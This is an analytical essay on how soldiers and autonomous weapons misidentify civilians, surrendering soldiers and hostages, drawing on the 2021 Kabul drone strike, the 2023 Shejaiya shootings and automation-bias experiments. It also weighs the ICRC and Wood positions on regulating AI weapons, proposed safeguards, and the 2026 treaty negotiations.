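On 26 August 2021 a suicide bombing at Kabul airport killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghan civilians. Three days later an American drone destroyed a white Toyota Corolla in a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport. The Air Force Inspector General's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) acknowledges that the strike killed three men and seven children, all civilians, and that the car posed no risk to American forces.

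In the press briefing transcript *General Kenneth F. McKenzie Jr. Commander of U.S. Central Command* (CENTCOM, 2021), McKenzie explained how the team controlling the strike chose the car. The team had received more than 60 reports of imminent threats in the preceding 36 hours, and according to several of them, ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, would use a white Corolla. As many as six drones were watching a compound linked to the group when such a car arrived.

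| Local time | What the video showed | What the team made of it, or matched it to |
|---|---|---|
| 8:52 | The car stops at the compound and its occupants receive a bag | Warnings about a white Corolla, and a computer bag used in the airport bombing |
| 11:19 | Three men unload bags and jugs | A report at about that time that an ISIS-K leader was dropping off supplies |
| 15:47 | The car leaves after men have loaded its boot | Explosives |
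| 16:51 | The car backs into a courtyard | The closest it had come to the airport all day |
| By 16:53 | A man walks up to the car | A co-conspirator |

The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was a long-serving aid worker, and one of his stops that day was at an aid organisation's office. The white Corolla is considered the most common vehicle on Afghan roads, according to The Intercept's *No Accountability in Military Probe of Kabul Drone Strike* (2021). The evidence for explosives was also slight. Military documents quoted in Fox News' *Afghan family continue to mourn lives lost in botched US drone strike* show that analysts relied on "the careful handling and size of the material", although people also handle harmless items such as crockery and laptops carefully.

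When a team has 60 reports to compare against, some of what an innocent person does in a day will match them. Suppose a driver does twelve things in eight hours that could look suspicious, and each has a 30 per cent chance of resembling something in the reports. On average 3.6 of them will match, and the chance of at least three matches is about 75 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why watching for longer can make a team more confident without making it more accurate. To judge accurately, the team would also have to count the acts that did not fit, such as a suspected bomber spending the day visiting offices and giving colleagues lifts.

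The inspector general called the team's mistake confirmation bias, the habit of noticing what supports a belief one already holds. The summary also listed breakdowns in communication as a cause. According to *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, the support teams could add context only through a chat channel. Lieutenant General Sami Said, who led the investigation, thought the intelligence had probably been sound and that the error was linking it to that house and that car.

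McKenzie said both that the strike was not rushed and that the team had no time to study the household's normal routine. Both can be true, because the team watched the car for eight hours but the courtyard for only two minutes. It fired while the car was stationary because it thought this would reduce the danger to civilians. CBS News reports that video from two minutes before the launch shows a child in the compound, and that nobody noticed at the time. A person detector might well have picked up the child, but it would not have corrected the belief that the car held a bomb. A program set to find white Corollas that stopped at the suspect compound would have picked out the same car.

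Said found no violation of law, because those involved had honestly believed in an imminent threat. In *Compliance Trap*, Holder (2022) uses the Uruzgan strike to criticise the idea that civilian harm is regrettable but acceptable whenever an attack complies with IHL. The Kabul strike is at least as strong a case against that idea. If an investigator can find that ten people died because behaviour was misread and that nobody broke the law, showing that an AI system is lawful does not show that it is safe for civilians.

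### Three hostages with a white cloth

On 15 December 2023, three Israeli hostages who had escaped from Hamas walked towards Israeli troops in Shejaiya, a district of Gaza City. They were shirtless, and one carried a stick with a white cloth on it. Fabian reports in *Initial IDF probe* (2023) that a soldier several dozen metres away thought they were bait in a trap, opened fire and shouted "terrorists!" He killed two of them, and the third, who was wounded, fled into a building.

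According to the IDF's final account, *The Findings of the Investigation into the Circumstances of the Deaths* (2023), commanders then ordered their troops to hold fire. About 15 minutes later, the battalion commander heard cries for help in Hebrew, repeated the order and called to the man to come towards him. The man did, and two soldiers who had not heard the order over the noise of a tank shot him dead.

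The first soldier had a limited view, according to the army. But *Battalion chief told hostage to approach* (Fabian, 2023) quotes the army's spokesman as saying the soldier had seen the white flag and reported it truthfully after the shooting. The soldier therefore seems to have recognised the sign but disbelieved it. His unit had met fighters in civilian clothes who tried to lure soldiers towards bombs. The first inquiry found that he and the soldier who killed the third man had broken the army's rules. The chief of staff later said the troops should have confirmed who the men were before firing.

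Of the three incidents, this one makes the strongest case for using machines. At 50 metres, the wide lens described earlier would show a half-metre cloth as about 17 pixels across, which is enough to detect. A weapon programmed to hold fire at a white cloth would have done so every time, without the fear that days of ambushes had produced. A radioed order to cease fire would have reached it despite the tank, unless someone was jamming the link. But an army that had come to see white cloths as bait could have programmed its weapons to ignore them.

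A senior officer said that the army had identified no Palestinian civilians in Shejaiya in recent days, and that the people it saw in civilian clothes were Hamas operatives, often unarmed. This view may have reinforced itself, because if troops classify every unarmed man there as an operative, they will keep finding no civilians. A model trained on their reports would learn to classify people the same way. After the shooting, the army told troops to look for signs of escaped hostages, including spoken Hebrew, raised hands and clothing. This would help another hostage more than a Palestinian resident carrying the same cloth, who might not speak Hebrew.

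Better recognition would have been of limited use in these three disasters. In Uruzgan somebody had seen the children, and in Shejaiya the soldier had seen the flag. Kabul was the only case in which everyone watching missed a visible person, and even there the larger mistake was misjudging the car. Three disasters cannot show how often people judge correctly, so they do not settle whether machines would do better.

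### The Center for Naval Analyses review

The Center for Naval Analyses (CNA), an American research organisation that advises the military, first looked for patterns in friendly fire, reconstructing each incident from investigation reports, data recorded by weapons and radios, and news coverage. It then applied the method to civilian harm in Iraq, Afghanistan, Syria, Somalia and Yemen. CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* puts the total at over 2,000 incidents in 20 years and finds that every one followed at least one of twelve pathways.

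Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, group the pathways under two main causes. In misidentification, the attacker takes civilians for the target. In collateral damage, the target is real but the attack also harms civilians. Counted from their description, the twelve are roughly these:

| Main cause | Pathway |
|---|---|
| Misidentification | Civilians look like a threat |
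| Misidentification | Civilians behave like a threat |
| Misidentification | Other information makes civilians seem a threat |
| Misidentification | Information about a real target becomes attached to civilians |
| Collateral damage | The attacker expects the harm and judges it proportionate |
| Collateral damage | The planners' estimate misses civilians who are already there |
| Collateral damage | Civilians move in after the estimate |
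| Collateral damage | Attackers in an unplanned strike overlook civilians |
| Collateral damage | Civilians move in around the moment of attack |
| Collateral damage | The weapon misses |
| Collateral damage | The weapon's effects spread to neighbouring areas |
| Collateral damage | A secondary explosion reaches civilians |

Misidentification accounted for "about half" of the cases in Afghanistan, where the American military had assumed that civilians died mainly because they were near real targets. Lewis and Ilachinski do not give the share for all 2,000 incidents. The true figure could be higher, because an army that mistakes a civilian for a fighter may record the death as a success and leave the incident out of the files, but the attacker has no reason to count bystanders killed beside a real target as enemies.

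A more accurate missile can spare people near a real target, but it can't protect a family whose car the attacker has mistaken for a car bomb. The New York Times found more such cases in over 1,300 confidential military assessments of reported civilian casualties. It describes a strike in Ramadi, Iraq, in November 2015, after observers saw a man dragging an "unknown heavy object" into a fighting position. The object was a child, who died. According to Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, a strike in May 2017 was carried out because of how fast a vehicle was travelling.

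Even without AI, soldiers and drivers misread one another at checkpoints in Iraq and Afghanistan. Soldiers aimed green lasers at approaching cars as a warning, but drivers took green to mean "go", and the soldiers fired when the cars did not stop. Forces in Afghanistan stopped firing warning shots after some hurt civilians, but CNA found that this increased civilian harm overall because soldiers had lost one of their few ways to warn people. In Iraq, such encounters caused more than 500 civilian casualties in the first half of 2005, and changes to tactics in the middle of that year significantly reduced the number.

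Lewis and Ilachinski propose giving AI narrow tasks with clear answers. Software could alert a crew when extra people enter the target area. Such arrivals were one of the leading causes of harm in recent American operations, partly because drone operators often zoom in just before firing. Software could also compare the latest image with the one planners used to estimate civilian harm and point out a newly parked car. It could warn that a drone is now following a different vehicle from the one it started with, or that a roof is marked with a red cross. Australia's armed forces have run field experiments on detecting protective symbols. Lewis and Ilachinski do not think AI is well suited to open-ended work such as devising a plan that needs no strike.

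For Kabul, they suggest that an alert about people entering the courtyard could have triggered an automatic pause. They also want software to keep a record of civilian places. The American military treats a visit to a suspected enemy address as evidence against a driver, but has no process for counting a visit to a charity's office in his favour. The record is the most valuable of their ideas for cases of misread behaviour, because it would make someone look for evidence against the first reading. But it needs accurate lists of offices, clinics and schools, and people who are willing to believe them.

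These are proposals, and Lewis and Ilachinski call their report a first step. They do not measure how many of the 2,000 incidents the alerts would have prevented. Because all the incidents ended in harm, they cannot be used to estimate how often the alerts would sound when nothing was wrong. Somebody comes into view every few seconds on a busy street, and a crew that receives constant alerts will start to ignore them.

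### People advised by machines

Crews may also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* by giving people random advice.

In each of twelve rounds, participants saw eight grey images of places for 0.65 seconds each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One image then returned without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried and how confident they were, and a robot randomly agreed half the time and disagreed half the time. Participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. They never learned whether they had been right. The first experiment used a life-sized humanoid robot or its projection, and the second, held online, used three virtual robots.

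| Measure | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Accuracy of first answer (%) | 72.1 | 65.0 |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed (%) | 53.8 | 41.3 |
| Identifications reversed after disagreement (%) | 58.3 | 67.3 |
| Identifications reversed after agreement (%) | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Decisions to fire or hold fire reversed after disagreement (%) | 61.9 | 66.7 |

The robot's appearance made little difference. In the second experiment, participants changed their identification in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with the humanoid and 65.1 per cent of those with a plain machine that answered in a text box. Their own uncertainty mattered more, since those who changed their answers had been less confident to begin with. Participants were also more reluctant to abandon a first answer of "civilian" than one of "enemy", so they kept some of their caution about killing.

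Holbrook and colleagues describe the participants as "dramatically disposed to overtrust". The numbers are striking, but part of the behaviour was reasonable given what participants knew. When two advisers give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them is right. If *p* is the participant's accuracy, *r* the robot's, and their errors are independent, the probability that the robot is right is

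*r*(1 − *p*) / [*r*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *r*)],

which exceeds one half whenever *r* is greater than *p*. For someone who is right 72 per cent of the time and believes the robot is right 90 per cent of the time, it comes to 78 per cent, so he should switch. In the second experiment, participants did rate the robot as better at the task than themselves, by 3.78 to 2.85 on a five-point scale. Their mistake was in believing this without evidence.

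Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might have noticed that a robot which disagreed with them half the time was faulty. This would have been difficult in twelve rounds. Two independent judges who are each right 72 per cent of the time disagree in 40 per cent of cases (2 × 0.72 × 0.28), or about five times in twelve, while the random robot would disagree six times on average. Soldiers in the field would have a similar problem, because they also seldom learn which of their identifications were correct.

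The experiments did not include a human adviser for comparison, so they do not show that people defer more to a machine than to a colleague. The participants were not chosen for military experience, and Holbrook and colleagues say that the task does not resemble real targeting. The result suggests that people who are unsure will follow confident advice of unknown quality, even when reminded during a simulation that mistakes could kill children.

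Later work suggests that people's willingness to accept a machine's advice depends on the kind of question. *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of military ethical decisions, compared a robot adviser with a human one. Participants often doubted that a program could understand morality, and none of those the robot advised mentioned following it blindly. This qualifies Holbrook's result but does not contradict it, because people may reject a computer's view on whether a killing is right and still accept its view on whether a blurred shape is a rifle, which they may see as a technical matter. Participants' own explanations are also weak evidence, since few people would write that they had simply obeyed.

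The software's wording may also affect how much operators trust it. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, a 2022 experiment on identifying targets, distrust was highest when the software said what it "thinks" a target is, and lower when it said it had "marked" one. The software gave no reasons in either case. If the wording was the cause, as the researchers suggest, a designer could make operators less wary just by having the software sound more certain. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, a 2025 paper on drones that accompany fighter pilots, argues that a pilot rushing through a list of targets may overlook a wrong one. This is plausible, but the paper reports no experiment on it.

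No published test appears to have asked soldiers and a current model to judge the same battlefield footage, with the truth about each person established afterwards. Lewis and Ilachinski cite a 2021 article on Chinese research that reported 92 per cent accuracy at identifying American military aircraft on runways. They give no human score for the same images, and identifying aircraft doesn't involve judging whether a person is surrendering or has changed sides. The 72 and 65 per cent scores in Holbrook's experiments measure memory for symbols. The YouTube tests described earlier scored people and models on the same questions, but didn't use military footage.

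### Rescue, detention and missed threats

A wrong reading can also harm people when nobody fires at them. Five days before the three hostages died in Shejaiya, Israeli troops heard voices in a building there shouting "help" and "hostages" in Hebrew. The troops suspected a trap and did not go in. They then directed helicopter and tank fire at the building, but the hostages survived. On 14 December drone footage showed signs reading "SOS" and "Help, 3 hostages" on another building, but the army again suspected a trap because blue barrels of a kind common at booby-trapped sites stood nearby. The suspicion was reasonable both times, but it left the hostages to approach the troops on their own.

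Threat warnings can also cut off an evacuation. McKenzie said that after the bombing American forces closed the gates of Kabul airport for a time, knowing that they would bring fewer people in. At least some of the warnings were sound, since rockets hit the airport the day after the drone strike. But the closures still harmed the people who could not get through the gates, and no count of strike casualties includes them.

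Presuming that the people killed in a strike were fighters can delay help for the survivors. After the Uruzgan strike, two command posts waited 12 hours to report likely civilian casualties, although the rules required them to report at once.

A mistaken detention is easier to correct than a mistaken strike because the person can explain himself and go home. Troops will therefore detain people on weaker evidence, and more of those detained will be innocent. If soldiers held everyone the system flagged at the crossing described earlier, most of the detainees would be civilians. A detainee who missed a hospital appointment, or spent months in custody because an interrogator trusted the flag, would suffer serious harm. No public count of detentions caused by military AI seems to exist, so the size of this problem is unknown.

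Civilians also die when forces fail to recognise an attacker. The bomber at Kabul airport killed at least 17 times as many Afghan civilians as the mistaken strike did. The Los Angeles Times, citing United Nations figures, reported that insurgents killed 1,630 civilians in Afghanistan in 2009, while NATO and Afghan forces caused 596 civilian casualties. An army that never fired on anyone whose status was in doubt would leave some of these attackers free to kill again and would lose more of its own soldiers.

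A false alarm can also contribute to a miss. Said told reporters that the Americans should have been following a different Corolla, which they never tracked. McKenzie said that limited resources had kept his forces from watching anyone else as closely as Ahmadi. Following Ahmadi therefore took drones that could have searched for the real threat.

Misidentification can also kill an army's own troops. The Los Angeles Times article *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan* describes a case in Helmand province in which the people involved were spread over four locations, including a drone crew in Nevada and an analyst in Indiana. As in Uruzgan, the people interpreting the video were far from those it showed.

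### Whether AI could lower the total

The case for AI rests on mistakes that people are known to make. While the crew concentrates on the car, software can check every frame for a child, which at thirty frames a second means 3,600 frames in two minutes. It can also search a whole day's footage for signs that a suspect is harmless, if someone sets it that task. Marguiles (2025), in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, cites legal scholars who argue that the duty to take constant care of civilians includes trying to use technology such as AI to inform those who plan attacks. On that view, an army with a tool that reliably found bystanders could be at fault for not using it.

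AI could make each strike less likely to harm civilians and still increase the total harm. If 2 per cent of 1,000 strikes harm civilians, there are 20 such incidents. If AI cuts the rate to 1.2 per cent but finds targets so quickly that the army carries out 2,000 strikes, there are 24. Lavender's reported speed at producing targets makes this a practical concern. Researchers would therefore need to know the total harm and the number of strikes as well as the rate per strike.

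They would also need to separate the effect of AI from that of better orders. In Afghanistan, forces that tracked civilian casualties and changed their tactics in response reduced the harm by 20 per cent within a year, according to Lewis and Ilachinski, whose organisation advised on the changes. An army that introduced AI and stricter rules together could not tell which had reduced the harm.

A safer way to begin would be to run the software on live video without showing anyone its output, and later compare its alerts with what investigators found. The comparison should include occasions when troops held fire, since these would reveal misses and needless alerts. If the software did well, the army could give it to randomly chosen units. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the rate of mistaken strikes from 2 to 1 per cent, at the usual significance level, the trial would need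 about 2,300 strikes with the software and as many without. A smaller trial could still measure how often crews noticed bystanders, which happens far more often than a mistaken strike.

The results of such a test would only be as reliable as the investigations behind the strike files. American officials initially called the Kabul strike "righteous". Micah Zenko, a political scientist who studies drone strikes, told The Intercept that the military changed its account only because outside investigators had examined the strike more thoroughly than it had. Kabul had many journalists. If the strike had happened in a remote valley, the files might still list Ahmadi as a bomber and the strike as a success, and anyone using them to test an AI system would mark the system wrong for identifying him as a civilian.

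## Limits, signals and human checks that have been proposed

Armies could more safely use software that misreads people if they limited where and when it can trigger a strike, or if protected people carried something its sensors could recognise. Lawyers disagree about whether such measures are enough. The ICRC wants states to ban autonomous weapon systems aimed at people. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Wood argues that foreseeable recognition errors can make particular uses of a weapon unlawful, but not the weapon itself.

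### The argument for a ban

The ICRC reaches its conclusion in these steps:

1. Each time an autonomous weapon system selects and strikes a person, that is a separate attack, which has to be lawful in itself.
2. A human has to judge whether an attack is lawful, and with these weapons the last opportunity is at activation.
3. Whoever activates the weapon must therefore ensure that every strike will be lawful, whoever triggers it, taking account of changes he can reasonably foresee.
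4. Human behaviour in war varies without limit, so a target profile written in advance cannot cover it.
5. Using these weapons against people therefore almost always carries a significant risk of breaking the law, so states should ban it.

The duty to "ensure" that every strike is lawful would be very hard to meet if it required certainty. Suppose each strike has a 99 per cent chance of being lawful and errors are independent. The chance that all twenty strikes in a series are lawful is then 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent. An infantry platoon could not promise perfection either. But the ICRC also writes that users must be able to predict a weapon's effects with "a reasonable degree of certainty", which is more workable. If that is the standard, the two sides disagree mainly about how much certainty is enough and whether software can provide it.

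Whether a significant risk justifies a ban is a policy choice. The ICRC says that existing law does not answer every question about these weapons and that states interpret it differently, which is partly why it wants a treaty. Its main precedent is the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. A 1996 protocol had only required precautions, such as fencing and monitoring minefields, and most states decided this was not enough. The ban left anti-vehicle mines legal. The comparison is imperfect because a camera distinguishes between targets better than a pressure plate does.

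### Wood's reply and the command post

Wood agrees that humans make the legal decisions, but he applies the rules to the attack a commander chooses to make. The law does not require the weapon itself to discriminate between lawful and unlawful targets, which a rifle cannot do. In his view, a commander must know a weapon's failings and avoid using it where they would cause unlawful harm. The weapon only needs to be predictable enough for the mission. A very important mission can justify even a poor weapon, because a large military advantage can permit more incidental harm to civilians. Wood's example is the bridge at Remagen, which the Allies needed intact to get their army across the Rhine quickly.

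Wood's main example is the enemy command post described earlier, where a bomb would kill all five to ten civilians inside and a drone that mistakes mops for rifles would kill three to five. He supposes that up to twenty civilian deaths would be proportionate, so either weapon would pass that test. But the bomb would also slightly endanger a few dozen office workers next door, and the duty to minimise civilian harm favours the drone.

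Unlike the bomb, which kills a cleaner because she is near the target, the drone kills her because it has selected her as a target. Additional Protocol I prohibits making civilians the object of attack, and no military advantage excuses a breach. If each shot is a separate attack, as the ICRC holds, the shot at the cleaner is an attack on a civilian.

Wood anticipates this objection and argues that neither the commander nor the drone breaks the rule. The commander directs the drone at a command post, which is a lawful target. The drone cannot break the law when it fires, because it is not an agent and only carries out a process, as a shell follows its trajectory. Wood therefore treats the cleaner's death as incidental harm, like a death from the bomb.

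This rightly holds the commander responsible, but it also supports the objection, because if the drone's behaviour traces back to him, so does the rule it follows. If he instead sent soldiers with orders to shoot anyone holding something long, they might kill the same three to five civilians, which is still fewer than the bomb would. Yet the order would tell them to ignore the presumption that, in case of doubt, a person is a civilian, and it is hard to see why writing the order into software would make it lawful. Wood could reply that soldiers, unlike this drone, can look twice at a mop, which is a reason to use the drone only when nothing better is available.

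The ICRC allows an army to consider the military advantage of several strikes together if they destroy one composite objective, such as an air-defence system. The command post might qualify. But this only affects how much incidental harm is acceptable, and the dispute is over whether the cleaner's death is incidental.

The example also leaves out surrender. The bomb kills everyone at once, but a drone that goes from room to room gives soldiers time to surrender. Wood's own reading of the law would arguably require the drone to recognise surrender or stop after a first strike.

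### Human approval before each strike

In the most direct check, the software finds a man, sends an operator his image and a label, and does nothing until the operator approves the strike. A weapon that works this way is not an autonomous weapon system. A looser check gives the operator a veto, and the weapon fires after, say, ten seconds unless the operator stops it.

If jamming cuts the link to a weapon that needs human approval, the weapon does not fire, which may leave the soldiers it was covering exposed. A weapon subject only to a human veto still fires, without anyone having checked the target, unless its designers make it stop when it loses contact. The ICRC asks for supervision and a means of intervening wherever feasible, and for self-destruction or self-neutralisation where these are not feasible.

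Ukraine's use of remotely controlled robots shows that an army can fight with a human controlling each shot, but not that the human will spare protected people. *A next-generation protective emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2024) mentions a human-operated drone in the same war that dropped grenades on an apparently injured soldier.

The other weakness of human checks is the time they take. If one operator supervises ten robots and each flags someone every two minutes, he has 12 seconds for each person, without a break. That is less than the 20 seconds that officers reportedly spent on each of Lavender's targets, and automation bias weakens a hurried check further. The man walking from the farmhouse to the shed would be in view for only seven seconds, so an operator who needed five seconds to decide, on a link with a one-second delay, would have one second left.

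In the ICRC's view, a weapon's speed does not excuse the lack of time for a human to intervene. If an army could feasibly have used another weapon that left time to intervene, or to warn civilians, the rules on precautions may require it to use that one. This argument is strongest when the targets are people on foot, who rarely move so fast that only a machine can respond, and weakest when the target is an incoming missile.

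### Attacking only objects, or only people who are firing

The ICRC would limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, so that the software doesn't have to interpret behaviour. Most existing autonomous weapons already attack only objects, and Wood thinks such weapons are the easiest to justify.

Wood warns that some anti-tank weapons, which identify vehicles by sound or ground vibration, can still mistake farm or construction machinery for tanks. Armoured ambulances are even harder to identify. According to Hinck and colleagues, armies use vehicles such as the M113 and the Boxer for both fighting units and medics, and a small painted emblem may be the only difference.

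They also describe the SMArt 155, an artillery shell that searches an area of about 7 hectares, within a radius of around 150 metres. It checks an object's shape, material and temperature, and attacks without human confirmation if two of the three match. An ambulance built on a troop carrier's hull could match on shape and material. The ICRC proposes limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, but it counts armoured personnel carriers among them, so this limit would not by itself protect the ambulance.

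For weapons aimed at people, a very narrow target profile would include only people who are firing. Microphones can detect the shot and cameras the flash, and a person who is shooting is neither unconscious nor surrendering. Wood's rule of waiting for an armed hostile act is slightly wider and leads to many of the same errors. A weapon that relied on gunfire alone could also kill a wedding guest who fires into the air.

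The evidence from a shot also goes out of date quickly. If the weapon takes four seconds to aim, the man has time to drop his rifle and raise his hands. The weapon would have to check again just before firing, so it would still need software that recognises surrender.

### Limits on area, time and number of strikes

A commander can also confine a weapon to a small area, switch it off after a set time and cap the number of strikes. Similar limits date back to at least 1907, when a convention on naval mines, cited by the ICRC, required certain mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them.

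These limits work by reducing the number of protected people who come within the weapon's reach. Suppose that civilians enter an area at a rate of 4 per square kilometre per hour, and that the weapon wrongly classifies 5 per cent of them as targets. If it covers a circle with a radius of 1 kilometre for an hour, about 12.6 civilians will enter the circle and the weapon will raise 0.63 false alarms on average, with a 47 per cent chance of at least one. If the commander cuts the radius to 250 metres and the time to ten minutes, the area falls by a factor of 16 and the time by a factor of 6. The chance of a false alarm then drops to about 0.7 per cent, with the same 5 per cent error rate.

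The calculation assumes that nobody is inside when the weapon starts. The ICRC would allow autonomous weapons only where no civilians are present, but a commander may be wrong about that. The Israeli army thought there were no civilians in Shejaiya when its soldiers shot the three hostages. A boundary that relies on satellite navigation can also move if the enemy feeds the weapon a false position, while an onboard timer is harder to interfere with.

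Limiting a weapon to a small area and a short time does much less to protect soldiers who are hors de combat. In a trench under attack, the soldiers who become protected are already inside that area, and often the attack itself wounds them. Capping the number of strikes helps more, because a weapon that strikes only once cannot go on to kill the soldiers it has just wounded. It could still hit someone who was already wounded, and clearing a whole trench would take many such weapons, each adding to that risk.

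### Surrender beacons

Another proposal is to give soldiers a small transmitter that sends an agreed radio signal when they want to surrender. A weapon that received the signal would hold its fire without having to interpret a gesture. The closest existing arrangement is probably Ukraine's hotline for surrendering to a drone, but its callers arrange the surrender with a human beforehand, not during a fight.

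A radio signal does not show which person sent it. If the beacon's reported position is accurate to 5 metres and the men in a trench stand 2 metres apart, the weapon can detect that someone is surrendering but not who. It could spare everyone nearby, including those still shooting, or try to match the signal to a gesture, which would again require it to recognise gestures correctly. Jamming could also block the beacon.

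Enemy armies would also have to agree on the surrender signal, either during a war or well before it. Commanders who fear mass surrender may withhold or confiscate the beacons. An unconscious soldier cannot activate one. A false signal is very easy to send, so a beacon would need some way of dealing with perfidy.

An army could not lawfully rely on surrender beacons alone, because raised hands would still count as surrender under Article 41. Even if nine in ten soldiers had a working beacon, weapons would still have to recognise the raised hands of the tenth. Designers might also treat a missing signal as proof that a soldier was still fighting, which would leave soldiers without a working beacon worse off than if beacons did not exist.

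### Emblems that sensors can read

The red cross emblem became an internationally accepted sign for the protection of wounded soldiers in 1864, and it depends on someone being close enough to see it. Hinck and colleagues, whose work the German defence ministry funded, point out that many weapons now travel a long way to targets nobody has inspected. A painted emblem is visible only in ordinary light. Bad weather, low resolution or an object in front can hide it, and a thermal camera may not register it. The SMArt 155 has no ordinary camera, so a red cross on a vehicle's side would not affect it.

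One proposed emblem would work at several frequencies, combining passive signs, which need no power, with active signs, which transmit light or radio. A passive sign might be a panel that reflects the cold sky and so stands out in a thermal image, or a metal reflector that returns a strong radar echo. The weapon would combine data from its sensors, use machine learning to recognise the emblem in poor conditions, and hold its fire if it detected the emblem. Much of the equipment for reading such signs already exists, since drones often carry ordinary and thermal cameras and a laser, and larger ones may carry radar.

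Several signs are more reliable than one. If smoke, mud or distance hides each of three signs 30 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all three are hidden only 2.7 per cent of the time. But a weapon that carries only a thermal camera can detect only one of them, so its failure rate stays at 30 per cent.

Some weapons could not detect any of these signals. Hinck and colleagues note that the Excalibur shell uses satellite navigation to reach its target, and that the grenades small drones carry usually have no sensors. With these weapons, someone has to notice the emblem before the weapon is fired or dropped. A digital record of protected places may also fail to prevent attacks. Hinck and colleagues cite attacks on medical facilities whose coordinates had been shared, including the 2015 American airstrikes that destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan,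 and killed 42 people.

Additional Protocol I already allows infrared markings, radio signals and radar beacons, so the law is less of an obstacle than getting rival armies to build weapons that respond to the same signs. The signs would also need protection against fakes, and Hinck and colleagues consider encryption and authentication for this purpose. For example, an ambulance could broadcast its position and the time with a digital signature that only an approved transmitter could produce. If an enemy recorded the message and replayed it elsewhere, the position or time would be wrong. The signature would not reveal that someone had moved a genuine transmitter to an ammunition truck.

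An emblem can protect only people who have one. The law reserves the red cross mainly for medical and religious personnel, so most civilians would have no right to display it, and they would also lack the equipment. A family in a cellar may not know that the system exists, and its batteries would run out once the power failed. An active transmitter also reveals its location to everyone, including a force that deliberately attacks hospitals.

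Giving the emblem to every resident would not solve this, because fighters living among them would get it too. Restricting the emblem does little for the civilians who don't carry it. In the crossing described earlier, 20 of the 1,000 people were fighters. If ten medics there carry perfect emblems and the weapon excludes them, it still has to identify 20 fighters among 990 people. The share of fighters rises from 2 per cent to 2.02 per cent, so the other 970 civilians depend on the software about as much as before.

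### What a useful test would contain

A commander can confine a weapon's errors to acceptable cases, as Wood supposes, only if the commander knows what those errors are. A useful test would stage the behaviour that causes errors and record the two kinds of error separately.

| Group or condition | What testers would stage | What they would count |
|---|---|---|
| Surrendering soldiers | Raised hands, slung rifles, white cloths, crews leaving vehicles, groups in which only some give up | False alarms |
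| False surrenders | The same gestures, followed by an attack | Whether the system honours the signal, and how fast it responds to the attack |
| Wounded soldiers | Crawling, convulsions, lying still near uninjured soldiers who are hiding | False alarms for the wounded, misses for the others |
| Disabled civilians | Crutches, wheelchairs, no response to spoken orders | False alarms |
| Other civilians | Spades, mops, phones, running, filming, farmers with rifles | False alarms |
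| Fighters | Attacks with and without visible weapons, in uniform and in ordinary clothes | Misses |
| Unfamiliar settings | All of these in a country, season and camera view absent from the training data | The change in both errors |

A single accuracy figure would hide the most important result, which is how many protected people a system wrongly classifies as targets. Suppose two systems each judge 500 protected people and 500 lawful targets, and both are right 95 per cent of the time. The first could wrongly classify 50 protected people as targets and miss no lawful targets, while the second wrongly classifies 5 protected people and misses 45 lawful targets.

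Tests that include false surrenders need particular care, because a system that fires on convincing fakes will also fire on genuine surrenders. Testers should reward a system that keeps its distance, gives an order and watches what happens. Disabled people should take part in the tests themselves, because actors playing them may move in the ways that designers expect.

The number of trials would be large but manageable. Testers need 299 trials without an error to be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 1 in 100. Running 299 trials for every combination of four protected groups (people surrendering, the wounded, disabled civilians and other civilians), two kinds of camera and three distances would take 7,176 trials, or 144 days at 50 a day. Soldiers should judge the same footage for comparison. Testers would have to repeat at least part of the work after a software update, since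 the ICRC holds that a change affecting how a weapon selects targets requires a new legal review.

No armed force is known to have published such a test. Neither the ICRC nor Wood cites one, although a bad result would have supported the ICRC's case and a good one Wood's. Armies may have run tests in secret. Additional Protocol I requires its parties to review the legality of new weapons but not to publish their findings, and an army has a reason to keep secret which gestures its weapons fail to recognise. An army could still publish the error rates for each group without releasing the footage or the technical details.

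### The rules in December 2026

No treaty specifically requires an autonomous weapon to recognise surrendering soldiers, wounded soldiers or civilians. The general rules of IHL apply instead. States affirmed this in 2019 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. The ICRC notes that UN General Assembly resolutions, which do not bind states, repeated this in 2023 and 2024.

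In August 2026 the heads of the UN and the ICRC called for urgent negotiations on a binding autonomous weapons treaty. The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* quotes their warning that the world was close to crossing a "moral red line" by letting machines target humans autonomously.

The Convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the 128 parties instead gave an expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument. The parties will decide afterwards whether it will be binding. The Convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing IHL already governs these weapons.

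Løvold (2026) supports a treaty but gives a specific account, in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, of how the text changed overnight. At about two in the morning, the draft still proposed to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. The expert group may still propose a ban on weapons aimed at people, or limits on area and time, but its mandate does not commit it to either.

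Support for binding rules is broad, but perhaps less firm than campaigners suggest. Stop Killer Robots uses the headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but Jurist describes the same 98 as supporting such an instrument or being open to negotiating one. These states could write a treaty outside the Convention, where opponents could not veto it, but it would not bind states that refused to join.

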